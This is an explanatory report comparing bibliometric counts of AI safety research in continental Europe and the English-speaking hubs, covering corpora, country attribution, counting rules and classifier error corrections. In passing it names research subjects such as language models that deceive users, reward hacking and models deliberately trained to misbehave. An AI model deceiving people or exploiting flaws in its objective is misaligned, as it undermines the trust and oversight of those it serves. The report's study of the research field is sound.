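# Counting AI safety research: how continental Europe compares with the Anglophone hubs

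## What the comparison covers and how a publication count is made

AI safety research studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm through malfunction, misuse or the pursuit of unintended goals. Bibliometrics measures research through its publications and the citations between them. Since 2020 several groups have applied it to AI safety, and some have sorted the papers by country or institution. Their counts offer funders and governments some evidence of how much of this research comes from continental Europe and how much from the few English-speaking cities where the leading Western AI companies and the research groups around them are based.

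Published counts disagree mostly because of differences in method, not counting errors. Producing a figure for a country from a set of papers takes half a dozen decisions, and two careful groups can make each of them differently.

### Who uses the counts

The best-known figure from this work is global and does not compare countries. In April 2024 the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, published *The state of global AI safety research*. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles on AI safety had appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. The news outlet Semafor, which was first to report the study, contrasted the 2% with the amount of public discussion about safety. Its reporter concluded that elected officials would probably achieve more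 by spending taxpayers' money on basic AI research than by passing a comprehensive AI bill. Semafor also reported that CSET had received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. DailyAI, a smaller outlet, used the figure in its headline, *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety*.

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), which *Science* published in May 2024, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues gave a similar figure for safety's share of AI publications, 1–3%, citing ETO's data and an earlier CSET study. They used it to support a call for large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use, and for governments to impose much stricter oversight. The University of Oxford repeated the percentage in a press release, *World leaders still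 need to wake up to AI risks*, just before an international AI summit. Semafor also reported the opposite reaction, that 30,000 papers is a lot for such a young technology. A count of papers can't settle which reaction is right, because that depends on how much research the problem needs.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) had already put the safety-relevant share of papers at top machine learning venues at about 2%. That figure covers a few selective conferences, while ETO's 2% covers the whole English-language AI literature, so the match does not confirm either number.

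Regional comparisons are also used in a separate argument about whether Europe is keeping up. The Max Planck Society's *AI under pressure* says Europe has fallen behind because the EU's share of publications fell from 37% in 2005 to 2015 to 30% in 2021, when China had 42% and the United States 28%. These figures cover all of AI, not safety specifically. In both periods, the shares for the EU, China and the United States add up to 100%, so they must be shares of what those three produced together, although the Society presents them as shares of the world's output. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, from September 2026, compares top researchers instead of papers and concludes that Europe "falters".

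The think tank CFG draws on the same worry in *AI Preparedness*, which urges the EU and its member states to invest in foundational AI safety science, partly to give Europe more influence over global standards. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, a catalogue of research agendas and their papers. Some counts compare sectors instead of regions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate AI papers and 6% of academic ones dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion or medical use, and argued that outside researchers therefore need data on AI systems in real use.

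### Two regions and the border between them

Continental Europe means the European countries other than the United Kingdom, including Switzerland, which is outside the EU. The Anglophone hubs are the San Francisco Bay Area, London, Oxford and Cambridge.

The United Kingdom is hard to classify because it is geographically European but contains three of the four hubs. If British papers are included in a European total that is then compared with the hubs, they are counted on both sides or on the wrong one. Few published figures separate the UK from continental Europe. ETO's 2024 study gives a share for "European authors" without listing the countries included, but that share very likely contains British papers, because ETO explicitly counts the UK as a European country in *Exploring trustworthy AI research, part two*.

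Figures for the EU leave out Switzerland, and with it the two federal institutes of technology in Zurich and Lausanne. For years before 2020, when Britain left the EU, readers also have to check whether the figures include British papers. In policy writing, "Europe" can also exclude the UK. CFG, for example, lists the UK with Canada, Japan, South Korea and India among the outside partners that Europe should work with.

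The hubs are even harder to isolate, because ETO's tables on AI safety list countries, organisations and companies but not cities or states. The United States therefore has to stand in for the Bay Area, and the United Kingdom for London, Oxford and Cambridge. The US total must overstate the Bay Area's output by a good deal. The ten organisations with the most safety articles include Stanford, Berkeley and Google, which are in the Bay Area, but also Carnegie Mellon in Pittsburgh, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology near Boston, Georgia Tech in Atlanta and Microsoft near Seattle.

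Some finer data exist, but not quite the right kind. Another ETO tool, PATHWISE, covers American regions, but *Updates to PATHWISE, our emerging technology talent tracking tool* describes data on jobs, not papers. AI World looked at who wrote the papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning, and named Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco as the hubs that increasingly shape the field. Its analysis covered all AI research, not just safety. COMET (2026) released a more promising dataset in February 2026, which matches author affiliations on the preprint server arXiv up to December 2025 to an international registry of research organisations. The registry records where each organisation is, so combining the dataset with a list of safety papers could give at least a rough figure for the Bay Area.

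### One paper through the chain

A hypothetical paper about detecting when a language model deceives its users has two authors at ETH Zurich and one at the University of California, Berkeley. They post it on arXiv one December, and a conference publishes it the following summer.

The paper first needs a record in a corpus, the collection of publication records used for the count. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has a corpus of over 280 million articles from five sources, including arXiv, according to its *Documentation*. The paper's preprint and conference version should end up as one record. ETO's software treats two records as the same article if, for instance, their titles match and either their abstracts or their authors' last names also match. It then keeps the earlier year. If the three authors had kept the work inside a company, it would have no record and would not be counted.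 Even public papers can take a while to enter the corpus, and ETO warns that the latest two years may be materially incomplete.

The next step is to decide whether the paper is about safety. Nobody can read every AI paper, so counters use a classifier, a model or rule that labels each paper as safety research or not. They judge the classifier by its precision, the share of papers labelled as safety research that really are, and its recall, the share of real safety papers that it finds. Most definitions of safety research clearly include a paper on deceptive models. But if the same experiments had been presented as a study of accuracy in dialogue systems, the classifier might have missed the paper, and neither country's count would have included it.

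Counters assign the paper to a country by affiliation, meaning the organisation that an author lists on it. ETO looks up the organisation in the Research Organization Registry and uses the country given there, such as Switzerland for ETH or the United States for Berkeley. Authors' birthplace and citizenship make no difference, although ETO loosely uses the term "author nationality" in notes to its tables. If one of the Zurich authors moves to Oxford a year later, the paper still counts for Switzerland. If the sources list no affiliations for it, the paper counts towards the world total but not towards any country's.

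Under full counting, each country with at least one author on a paper gets one whole paper, so Switzerland and the United States get one each for the invented paper. Under fractional counting, one paper is divided among its authors' countries so that the shares add up to one. If every author carries equal weight, Switzerland gets two thirds and the United States one third. Continental Europe and the hubs are therefore equal under full counting, but Europe gets twice the hubs' share under fractional counting. ETO uses full counting, as does Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026), which republishes CSET's figures on AI research for a general audience. If the comparison is between the EU and the United States, full counting gives the United States one paper and the EU none, because Switzerland is not in the EU.

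Many comparisons then give extra weight to papers that other researchers cite often. A top-cited paper is among the 10% most cited for its topic and publication year. If the invented paper qualifies, it enters a second, much shorter table, where one paper changes a country's share by more. Because ETO keeps the earlier year, the paper is compared with others from the year of its preprint, most of which have had up to eleven more months to collect citations.

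The last step is to divide by the number of researchers, since the United States is so much larger than Switzerland. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), the work of one person employed full time, so a professor who spends half the week on safety counts as 0.5. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that Switzerland had 50 FTEs in safety research and the United States 1,000. If each country is credited with one paper, that is 0.02 papers per Swiss researcher and 0.001 per American researcher, and the equal count becomes a twentyfold Swiss lead. Miscounting the researchers by a factor of two would change that lead as much as miscounting the papers by a factor of two.

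These counts do not measure uptake, which is the use of a research result in how a developer trains, tests or protects its models. Uptake matters most at the frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Evidence of it can appear in a system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. If a system card cited the invented paper as the source of a deception test, that would be fairly direct evidence of uptake, but the citation would not appear in any table of national output.

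### A short history of the counts

Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), at the University of Zagreb, made an early attempt in *AI safety*. They noted that the field had plenty of surveys but hardly any numbers, and set out to measure trends and find gaps. They searched Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar for work from 1985 to 2019 on eleven topics, ranging from AI ethics and fairness to reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in the objective its designers gave it. They adjusted their queries in Scopus until about 90% of a sample of the results was relevant (a precision of about 90%), then ran the same queries in the other two databases. They report no figure for recall.

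Juric and colleagues broke their results down by topic, year, journal and keyword, not by country. They found a marked rise in activity from 2015 on, driven mainly by interpretability and explainability (work on understanding how a model reaches its outputs). They acknowledged that their queries could over- or undercount, that a good deal of interesting work appears only in preprints or blog posts, and that they had not read all of the papers. Their keyword table is another reason for caution. Its 929 entries for fuzzy systems and 738 for genetic algorithms suggest that the searches picked up a lot of older work on explainable software, which differs from what most people now mean by AI safety.

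In February 2022, Helen Toner and Ashwin Acharya published a CSET study of research clusters in three areas of AI safety. It is the earlier study that Bengio and colleagues cite alongside ETO's data.

ETO opened its *Research Almanac* in May 2023, with a different aim from the Zagreb group's. It is a public dashboard of English-language research on emerging technologies that shows who publishes as well as what they study. In the launch post, ETO said visitors could use it to find out, for example, how much of AI research concerns safety or how much European authors contribute to robotics. ETO explained that AI safety had no authoritative journal of its own and no single category in the main research repositories, so CSET's analysts wrote their own, deliberately broad definition and built a classifier to apply it.

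The data behind the Almanac have changed since then. In 2025 *Still a drop in the bucket* extended the safety count to the end of 2023 and again found that safety made up about 2% of AI research. ETO rebuilt the corpus the same year. *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates* describes a new method for identifying affiliations, which added more than 3.5 million links between papers and countries, and the removal of Web of Science, which cut roughly 7% of the corpus's publications. ETO found that the loss was fairly even across regions, but the corrected affiliations lowered some counts. A country's figure from 2024 can therefore differ from its figure in the current version, last updated in August 2026, even if the papers its researchers published are the same.

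Other groups have made related or narrower counts. *Responsible AI* (2024) mapped publications under that label and ranked the most productive institutions. The newest count, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026), covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine learning conferences. A language model labelled each paper from its title and abstract, and classed 4.2% as safety. The research team wanted an overview to help people decide what to research next, so they traced papers to organisations and funders rather than countries. Google DeepMind, for example, appears on 107 of the safety papers, but the count does not separate its London staff from its California staff.

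## The published counts and the databases behind them

Two current counts show how much AI safety research each country publishes. In both, the United States publishes far more than any European country. Germany, the largest continental producer, publishes 22% as many papers as the United States in one count and 17% in the other. A third count is more recent and easier to check, but it doesn't sort papers by country.

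### What each count found

ETO's Research Almanac has the widest coverage. Its current figures are for English-language articles from 2019 to 2024. The United States has 11,829, or 21% of the world total, and China has 6,772 (12%). Germany is third with 2,588, just ahead of the United Kingdom with 2,471 and India with 2,327. The percentages imply a world total of about 56,000.

France (1,159) and Italy (1,047) are the only other continental European countries in the table, which lists ten countries and ends with Japan at 931 articles. Switzerland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden must each have 931 or fewer, but their exact counts are not given. The counts for Germany, France and Italy add up to 4,794, nearly twice the British number and 41% of the American one. This sum is slightly too high because it counts an article with German and French authors twice. As a total for continental Europe,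 it is too low, probably by a wide margin, because it leaves out all the smaller producers.

Carnegie Mellon University leads the institutions with 646 articles, followed by Tsinghua University with 588. The Technical University of Munich, ninth with 340, is the only European institution in the top ten. No British university is in the top ten, although the United Kingdom as a whole has nearly the same number of articles as Germany. Among companies, Google leads with 363 articles. The only European company in the top ten is the German engineering group Robert Bosch, which has 93, more than Nvidia. OpenAI and Anthropic are not in the top ten, so neither can have more articles than Baidu, which is tenth with 76.

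The second count, from the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), covers papers on "responsible AI" at six conferences. AAAI, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS are large general conferences on AI and machine learning, while AIES and FAccT specialise in ethics and fairness. In 2025 the six accepted 1,521 responsible-AI papers, 19% more than in 2024.

China had 812 of these papers and the United States 394, followed by Singapore (112), the United Kingdom (103), Hong Kong (98), Australia (84) and Germany (68). Italy was tenth with 29, after South Korea and Canada. The ten figures add up to more than the total of 1,521, so Stanford HAI must credit some papers to more than one country. France and Switzerland weren't in the top ten, so neither can have had more than 29 papers. That is surprisingly low for Switzerland, given its two large federal institutes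 of technology.

Only 641 of the 1,521 papers deal with security and safety. The others are about fairness, transparency or privacy. The country figures combine all of these subjects, so a country could rank high without publishing much on safety.

The third count is the AI Safety Research Tracker, the project behind *How much of ML research is about AI safety*. It found 2,328 safety papers among the 55,794 that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS have accepted since 2019. Safety's share of accepted papers was 0.3% in 2019, 0.7% in 2020 and 2021, 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. It then rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. Stanford HAI's estimate of the share at the same three conferences has stayed near 8% since 2019, mainly because its definition includes older subjects such as fairness.

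The tracker's team publishes its code, its language model prompts and its data, and readers can search all 2,328 papers on a website. Anyone could add a breakdown by country, since each entry links to the paper, which lists the authors' affiliations.

The organisation figures are a poor substitute for a country split. To produce them, the team searched the papers for names from its own list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The three organisations that led the most papers are MATS, a research fellowship programme based mainly in Berkeley (48 papers), the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). But only about 600 of the 2,328 papers have a confirmed link to any name on the list, and for 2026 the figure is 150 of 954. This part of the analysis misses a professor in Munich or Zurich who works on safety without money or mentoring from a specialist organisation,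 and most of the field's recent growth comes from such researchers.

| | ETO, Research Almanac | Stanford HAI, AI Index | *How much of ML research is about AI safety* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it looks | Merged Academic Corpus | Six AI conferences | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS |
| Years | 2019–2024 | 2025 | 2019–2026 |
| Subject | AI safety, broadly defined | Responsible AI | AI safety, narrowly defined |
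| Papers | About 56,000 (implied) | 1,521 | 2,328 |
| United States | 11,829 | 394 | No split by country |
| China | 6,772 | 812 | – |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 103 | – |
| Germany | 2,588 | 68 | – |
| France | 1,159 | 29 or fewer | – |
| Italy | 1,047 | 29 | – |
| Germany ÷ United States | 0.22 | 0.17 | – |
| United Kingdom ÷ United States | 0.21 | 0.26 | – |

The difference between the two German ratios is weak evidence because 68 papers is a small number. With 18 more, Germany would have reached 0.22 at the six conferences too. The American count is also unstable. Stanford HAI reports 788 American papers in 2024, twice as many as in 2025, even though the conferences' total grew between those years.

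The British ratio instead rises from 0.21 to 0.26. Germany publishes slightly more than the United Kingdom in the broad literature but a third less at the conferences. This may be because British researchers are better represented at selective conferences, but that is only a guess, since the two counts also differ in their years and definitions.

China's position is much less certain than Germany's. It has 0.57 times as many papers as the United States in the Almanac and 2.06 times as many in the AI Index. In the related field of AI bias, *Whose fairness?* (2026) counted 389 American papers, 79 British and 60 Chinese. That puts China's ratio to the United States at 0.15 and Britain's at 0.20, which is close to Britain's ratio in the Almanac. Whether China or the United States leads therefore depends on the count used, but the United Kingdom and Germany are far behind the United States in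 every count.

### Where the records come from

The Almanac's articles come from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO)'s Merged Academic Corpus, which combines five sources: arXiv; The Lens, a commercial database of papers and patents; Papers with Code, which collects machine learning papers with their software; and Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large open catalogues that cover every discipline. A paper missing from one source may well be in another, but ETO warns that errors in any source can carry over into the merged record. Licences prevent ETO from releasing the raw corpus, so outsiders can't recount the Almanac's articles by continent.

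Many records are incomplete. Across all disciplines, 21% of the articles in the corpus have no author data and 51% have no abstract. ETO also has no country for 28% of the organisations in the corpus. The records for AI articles may be better, but the Almanac's figures suggest that many of them also lack a country. The counts for its top ten countries add up to 31,796, which leaves at least 23,000 articles without an author from any of the ten. No other country can have more than Japan's 931 articles, so it would take at least 25 more countries with that many to account for the rest. It is much more likely that thousands of these articles have no country on record.

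Missing country data makes every national percentage too low. It affects the ratio of Germany to the United States only if it is more common for one country than the other, which is a good reason to compare ratios instead of shares of the world total. Affiliations are probably missing most often for preprints that never reached a journal or conference. If so, the missing data lowers the Anglophone hubs' counts more than continental Europe's, because safety researchers in the hubs often publish outside journals.

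*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, by Ilan Strauss and colleagues, used OpenAlex and found no Anthropic papers in it. OpenAlex omits work that companies publish only on their own websites, but it includes most arXiv papers. Some of Anthropic's papers were therefore probably in the database but not credited to the company, and so not counted in the American total.

Strauss and colleagues filled the gap by collecting research from the Anthropic and OpenAI websites, partly with a list that another team had assembled. They included research blog posts but left out system cards, product promotions and posts that only repeated a paper. They used online services to fill in missing abstracts and citation numbers, but 92 papers still had no abstract. The data also appear to lack one of OpenAI's most influential papers, in which Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used human feedback to train language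 models to follow instructions. They include only an earlier version, under another title and without citations. Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they acknowledge that their sample probably understates the companies' influence as a result.

The other two counts come from conference proceedings. Each conference has a definite list of accepted papers, so counters know how many papers they have to sort and can finish within months of the event. But these lists contain only a small part of the literature. From 2019 to 2024, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS accepted 31,566 papers on all subjects. For the same years, the Almanac counts about 56,000 papers on safety alone, while the tracker counts 585. Much of that hundredfold difference comes from the definition of safety, but the Almanac's count is also larger than the total number of papers the three conferences accepted,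 so a large part of it must come from journals, preprint servers and other conferences.

### Which region each gap disadvantages

The Almanac includes an article if either its title or its abstract is in English. This rule mainly lowers the count for China, whose journals the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) can no longer easily obtain, so ETO advises particular care with its figures for China. Continental Europe is affected less, because a French article with an English abstract still counts and AI researchers in Europe publish mostly in English. German, French and Italian each account for at most 5% of titles in the corpus across all disciplines, since Japanese, the most common language after English, accounts for 5%. The rule may exclude more European work on law and policy, where national languages matter more.

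The Almanac's tables end in 2024, but 1,743 of the tracker's 2,328 safety papers, or three quarters, are from 2025 and 2026. This lag can distort the comparison because countries' output has grown at different rates. In the Almanac, American output grew by 66% from 2019 to 2024, British by 119%, German by 139% and Chinese by 365%. German output therefore rose by 44% relative to American output. If that trend has continued, the current German ratio is well above the 0.22 average for the whole period, and the lag puts continental Europe at a disadvantage in the comparison.

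Stanford HAI's AI Index contradicts this, reporting that Europe's output at the six conferences grew until 2023 and then fell in both 2024 and 2025. The report mentions this in one sentence and gives no European totals, so it is hard to know how large the fall was. Both trends could be real if Europeans are publishing more safety research overall but less of it at these conferences.

Leaving out company reports mostly lowers the hubs' counts, since OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco, but the effect on a plain count of papers is small. Strauss and colleagues found the equivalent of 64 papers on generative AI from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic between January 2020 and March 2025, after dividing credit for papers with outside co-authors. If all 126 were about safety and the Almanac had missed every one, adding them to the American total would leave the German ratio at 0.22. Adding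 twice as many would lower it to 0.21. The omission matters much more in counts that weight papers by influence, because a few of the missing papers are among the most cited in the field.

No one outside the companies, including ETO, can estimate how much company research stays unpublished. Most of the unpublished safety research is probably in the hubs, since the leading Western developers are concentrated there.

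**Forum posts.** A good deal of safety research appears only on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites with close ties to the Bay Area's safety community. None of the three counts covers either site. The tracker's team says that posts, preprints, reports and workshop papers, which its count misses, make up a large part of the field. The tracker's counts by topic give some idea of what is missing. The tracker lists only nine papers on control, which means keeping a model from doing damage even if it has harmful goals, and five on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. Much of the early work on both topics came from Bay Area groups, particularly Redwood Research and Anthropic.

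Including forum posts would therefore probably lower Germany's ratio to the United States, possibly by more than company reports would, because there are thousands of posts. But many are short comments or opinion pieces, and a counter would have to decide which ones are research. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, another recent database, still had no settled method for adding forum posts. Authors often don't list an affiliation on a post, and some use pseudonyms, so a split by country would be difficult even with a complete collection.

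**Selective conferences.** The AI Index and the tracker both leave out journals and the two main European conferences in the field, ECAI and ECML PKDD. They also leave out workshops, where researchers often present early results. Leaving out workshops lowers every region's count, but leaving out the journals and European conferences probably lowers continental Europe's share, so conference counts are likely to understate Europe's share of the academic literature. Germany and Italy both have lower counts relative to the United States in the AI Index than in the Almanac, which is consistent with this. The evidence is weak, though, because the size of the difference depends on the unstable American figure.

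Because of these gaps, the Almanac's 0.22 may be somewhat too low as a current figure for Germany if only academic papers are counted. It is more likely to be too high for safety research of every kind, including company reports and forum posts.

### A sample without European universities

The study by Strauss and colleagues can't serve as a fourth source for the regional comparison because of how the team chose its sample. The study names institutions and includes 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, but it covers only five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). The team chose the universities for their significant contributions to the field, which is reasonable for a study that compares companies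 with leading universities.

A paper enters the sample if at least one author belongs to one of the eleven institutions. The team then uses fractional counting, by institution instead of country. The invented paper from the previous section, with two authors at ETH Zurich and one at Berkeley, would qualify because Berkeley is one of the eleven. Berkeley would get a third of a paper, and ETH's two thirds would not be counted. If all three authors had been at ETH, the paper would not be in the sample.

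The only large European presence in the sample is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. The study combines DeepMind's papers with those of the rest of Google, so even the British share can't be counted separately. Strauss and colleagues conclude that a handful of companies dominate research on AI governance. They base this on a comparison with six American universities, and they don't compare either group with institutions in Munich, Zurich or Paris.

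### The search for a European total

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI safety papers for continental Europe. The closest figure is from an earlier Almanac release, in which the Emerging Technology Observatory found that 18% of safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had European authors, very probably including British authors. Stanford HAI maps responsible-AI papers from 2019 to 2025 by country, but it groups countries into bands such as 51–150 or 151–500 papers, which are too wide to add up to a useful total for the continent.

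The counts that do focus on Europe cover AI in general. AI World's *The EU AI ecosystem 2023–2025* (2026) ranks EU cities by their AI research output in 2025. Paris leads with 891, followed by Madrid with 290, Rome and Munich with 277 each, and Milan with 268. A city's AI output is a poor guide to its country's position in safety research. The Almanac has more than twice as many safety articles for Germany as for France, which is compatible with the city ranking because German research is spread over more cities.

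*Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (2025) puts the EU's share of the world's AI publications at 22–23% between 2005 and 2015. In 2015 the EU was ahead of both the United States (about 16%) and China (17%). In safety, by contrast, the Almanac's American total is more than twice that of the three largest EU producers combined. This may mean that continental Europe is weaker in safety than in AI generally, although the years don't match and the safety figure leaves out the smaller EU countries.

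Europe looks stronger in an older analysis of a related subject. ETO's *Exploring trustworthy AI research with the Map of Science, part 2* examined 18 groups of closely related papers, about 30,000 in all, on topics such as privacy, explainability and fairness. At least one European country was among the top three producers in 13 of the groups. The news outlet Science|Business named the University of Luxembourg, Darmstadt University of Applied Sciences and the French research centre EURECOM among the world leaders in ETO's data.

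A tally of top-three places favors Europe, however, because third place in a small group counts as much as first place in a large one, and because Europe has many countries that could take a place while the United States has only one entry. The tally also includes the United Kingdom, which is third in the country ranking that Science|Business reports, one place ahead of Germany. The current Almanac puts Germany ahead of the United Kingdom.

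A proper European count is possible with public data, and the Country Activity Tracker, an online tool from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), looks like the easiest way to get one. ETO says users can compare AI activity for any group of countries and look at particular subfields, and it has recommended the tool to readers who want to know more about AI safety research. The downloadable data behind the tool, *Country AI Activity Metrics*, give the number of articles for each country, field and year. Adding up the figures for European countries would give too high a total, however, because papers with authors in several of them would be counted more than once.

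It is also unclear which version of the corpus ETO's tool (*CAT* for short) uses. Its page showed an update on 11 December 2025 but still credited Web of Science, which ETO had removed from its corpus earlier that year. The credit may just be out of date. If it isn't, the tool's totals won't match the Almanac's.

A better method starts from individual papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory publishes a free dataset, the Emerging Technology Overlay for OpenAlex, that marks which works in OpenAlex its models classify as AI safety research. A researcher could select those works, look up their authors' institutions in OpenAlex, and count each paper with at least one author in continental Europe once, however many European countries its authors work in. The same procedure would give totals for the United States and the United Kingdom, and the researcher could decide how to classify Switzerland.

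The result would still differ from the Almanac's, because OpenAlex is only one of the five sources in ETO's corpus. It would omit works without an English title or abstract, because they have no label. Whoever does the count would also need to add the Anthropic papers by hand, as Strauss and colleagues did, or the American total would be slightly too low.

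## Deciding which papers are safety research

A recount from OpenAlex could produce a European total, but that total would still depend on ETO's decisions about which papers are safety research. Stanford HAI and the AI Safety Research Tracker use very different criteria.

### What ETO includes and leaves out

Under the definition ETO published in June 2023, an article counts as safety research if its main subject is how to make AI systems work as intended in real use, "with minimal adverse side effects". A system that does well in the laboratory can still fail outside it because real data differ from the training data or because someone feeds it malicious inputs.

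Many topics normally qualify as safety research. One is robustness, which means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. Others are explainability, undesired bias, alignment with human values and intentions, monitoring and control, and testing under the conditions in which people will use the system. Training for users and developers can also count.

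ETO does not count most work on privacy-preserving machine learning as safety research. It also excludes research agendas, studies of the field itself and arguments about what fairness ought to mean. It usually excludes policy research too, because such research tries to change developers' incentives and affects the systems they build only indirectly. Research that uses AI against a problem that would exist without AI, such as crime or hacking, doesn't count either. If the subject of an article is unclear, annotators assume that it doesn't qualify.

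Some of ETO's examples are close calls. An article on how to make a system follow utilitarian values would probably count as safety research, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics are better than duty-based ethics, and that developers should therefore prefer them, probably would not. An article on how AI might eventually destabilise some kinds of government would not count, because the harm doesn't come directly from what a deployed system does.

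ETO warns that its definition is broad, so people with a more specific concern, such as the long-term risks of more capable systems, may be looking at figures for a different body of research. The effect on the regional comparison is hard to predict. Leaving out policy papers probably removes some legal research on the EU's AI Act from continental Europe's count, but Oxford and London also have large groups working on AI governance.

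### How the classifier applies the definition

For subjects such as robotics, CSET could train its models on arXiv papers, which authors and editors tag by subject. arXiv has no tag for AI safety, so the Emerging Technology Observatory had to make its own training examples. It collected articles that might concern safety, some from relevant conferences and workshops, and its staff labelled 2,806 after reading the titles and abstracts.

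Other CSET researchers independently relabelled 256 of these articles using the same detailed definition. The two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time and differed on 64 articles. Some of the agreement must be due to chance. Two annotators who each picked 31% of the articles at random as safety research, about the share implied by ETO's test results, would still agree on 57% of them.

A few thousand examples aren't many for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision, in which simple rules produce a large number of imperfect labels. It added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the labelled ones, then split the total into 15% for developing the rules, 15% for validation and 70% for training. The development articles yielded 83 rules, called labelling functions. Sixty-nine match particular words, text patterns, venues or publication years, and 14 use clusters of articles with similar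 wording. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on the development articles.

Each function can vote on an article or abstain. The average article received about five votes, and the votes conflicted on roughly a tenth of articles. The software combined the votes into one "weak" label per article. ETO then trained a model to predict these labels using logistic regression, a simple statistical method that calculates a probability from weighted inputs. It ran the model on all English-language AI articles in its corpus.

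On the validation articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. More than a quarter of the articles it labelled as safety research were about something else, and it missed about a fifth of the actual safety articles. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports higher precision for three other CSET classifiers: 80% for cybersecurity, 86% for chip design and manufacturing, and 88% for large language models. An article must also pass ETO's general AI classifier before it can count as safety research, so any errors at that step add to these.

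ETO doesn't publish error rates by country, but there is reason to think they differ. An article about software that spots drowsy drivers is outside the definition because it uses AI against an existing danger, but it shares much of its vocabulary with articles about whether a self-driving car's own software is safe, which are inside. Germany has a large car industry, and ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* lists Bosch and BMW among the companies that publish most on autonomous systems. The classifier could well confuse the two kinds of article more often in German research than in American research.

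The functions that use publication years could also affect the comparison. If they favour recent articles, they slightly raise the counts for countries whose output has grown quickly, such as Germany, where output has grown about twice as fast as in the United States.

### Correcting a count for the classifier's errors

Precision and recall together allow a rough correction. If a classifier labels 1,000 papers as safety research and its precision is 73.1%, then 731 of them really are. Those 731 are only the share of real safety papers that the classifier found, which is its recall, so dividing by the recall gives the full number:

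true count = labelled count × precision ÷ recall

The Almanac has roughly 56,000 articles, so the corrected count is 56,000 × 0.731 ÷ 0.798, or about 51,300. The classifier wrongly includes about 15,100 articles and misses about 10,400, so the errors largely cancel out.

If precision and recall were the same everywhere, the correction would multiply each country's count by 0.92, and the United States would still have about 4.6 times as many articles as Germany. The ratio changes only if precision or recall differs between the two countries. Suppose, with invented figures, that precision is 80% for American articles and 65% for German ones, while recall is 79.8% for both. The corrected ratio would then be higher than 4.6.

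| | United States | Germany | United States ÷ Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as safety research | 11,829 | 2,588 | 4.6 |
| Precision (invented) | 80% | 65% | – |
| Correctly labelled | 9,463 | 1,682 | 5.6 |
| Corrected count | 11,859 | 2,108 | 5.6 |

The American count grows from 4.6 to 5.6 times Germany's, which lowers Germany's ratio to the United States from 0.22 to 0.18. The AI Index ratio is 0.17, so unequal errors alone could explain most of the gap between the two counts. Swapping the two precisions would cut the American lead to 3.7 times. Differences in recall have the opposite effect, because a country whose papers the classifier often misses needs a larger upward correction.

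Germany's lead over the United Kingdom is only 117 articles, which makes it far less secure. It would disappear if precision were 73.1% for British articles and 69.8% for German ones. That 3.3-point gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the measured precision. If the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) spread its hand-labelled articles evenly, only about 420 were available for validation, and the true precision could easily be seven percentage points higher or lower. ETO calls its numbers "fuzzy estimates" and has cautioned that a shift of a couple of points between American and European authors may mean nothing.

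A bigger problem is that safety research was overrepresented in the validation articles. ETO's published scores imply that it made up about 31% of them, compared with around 3% of AI research as a whole. ETO counts nearly 200,000 articles on medical AI, roughly 10% of English-language AI research, which implies about two million AI articles in total. When safety papers are rare, the classifier has many more irrelevant articles to mislabel, so its precision can drop sharply.

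The classifier wrongly labelled about 13% of the irrelevant validation articles as safety research. Its error rate across the whole corpus must be lower, because at 13% it would have labelled over 250,000 articles. The irrelevant articles in ETO's sample were probably harder to classify than average, as ETO had picked them as possible safety papers. The corrected figure of 51,300 is still very rough, because even small error rates matter in a corpus of two million articles. If the classifier wrongly labels 0.5% of the irrelevant articles, its precision is about 83% and the true count is about 58,000. If it wrongly labels 2%, its precision is about 30% and the true count is about 21,000.

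Outsiders could measure precision by country because CSET publishes its labels for papers in OpenAlex. Reading 200 labelled American papers and 200 labelled German ones would reveal a gap as large as the one in the invented example. Recall is much harder to check because, if the published recall is right, a reader would have to read nearly 200 unlabelled AI articles to find one safety paper the classifier missed.

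### Keywords and a language model

For the AI Index, Stanford HAI collected papers from the websites and repositories of six conferences and searched them for keywords in four categories. People checked the papers that contained the most ambiguous keywords, such as "bias", and a language model screened the rest by title and abstract.

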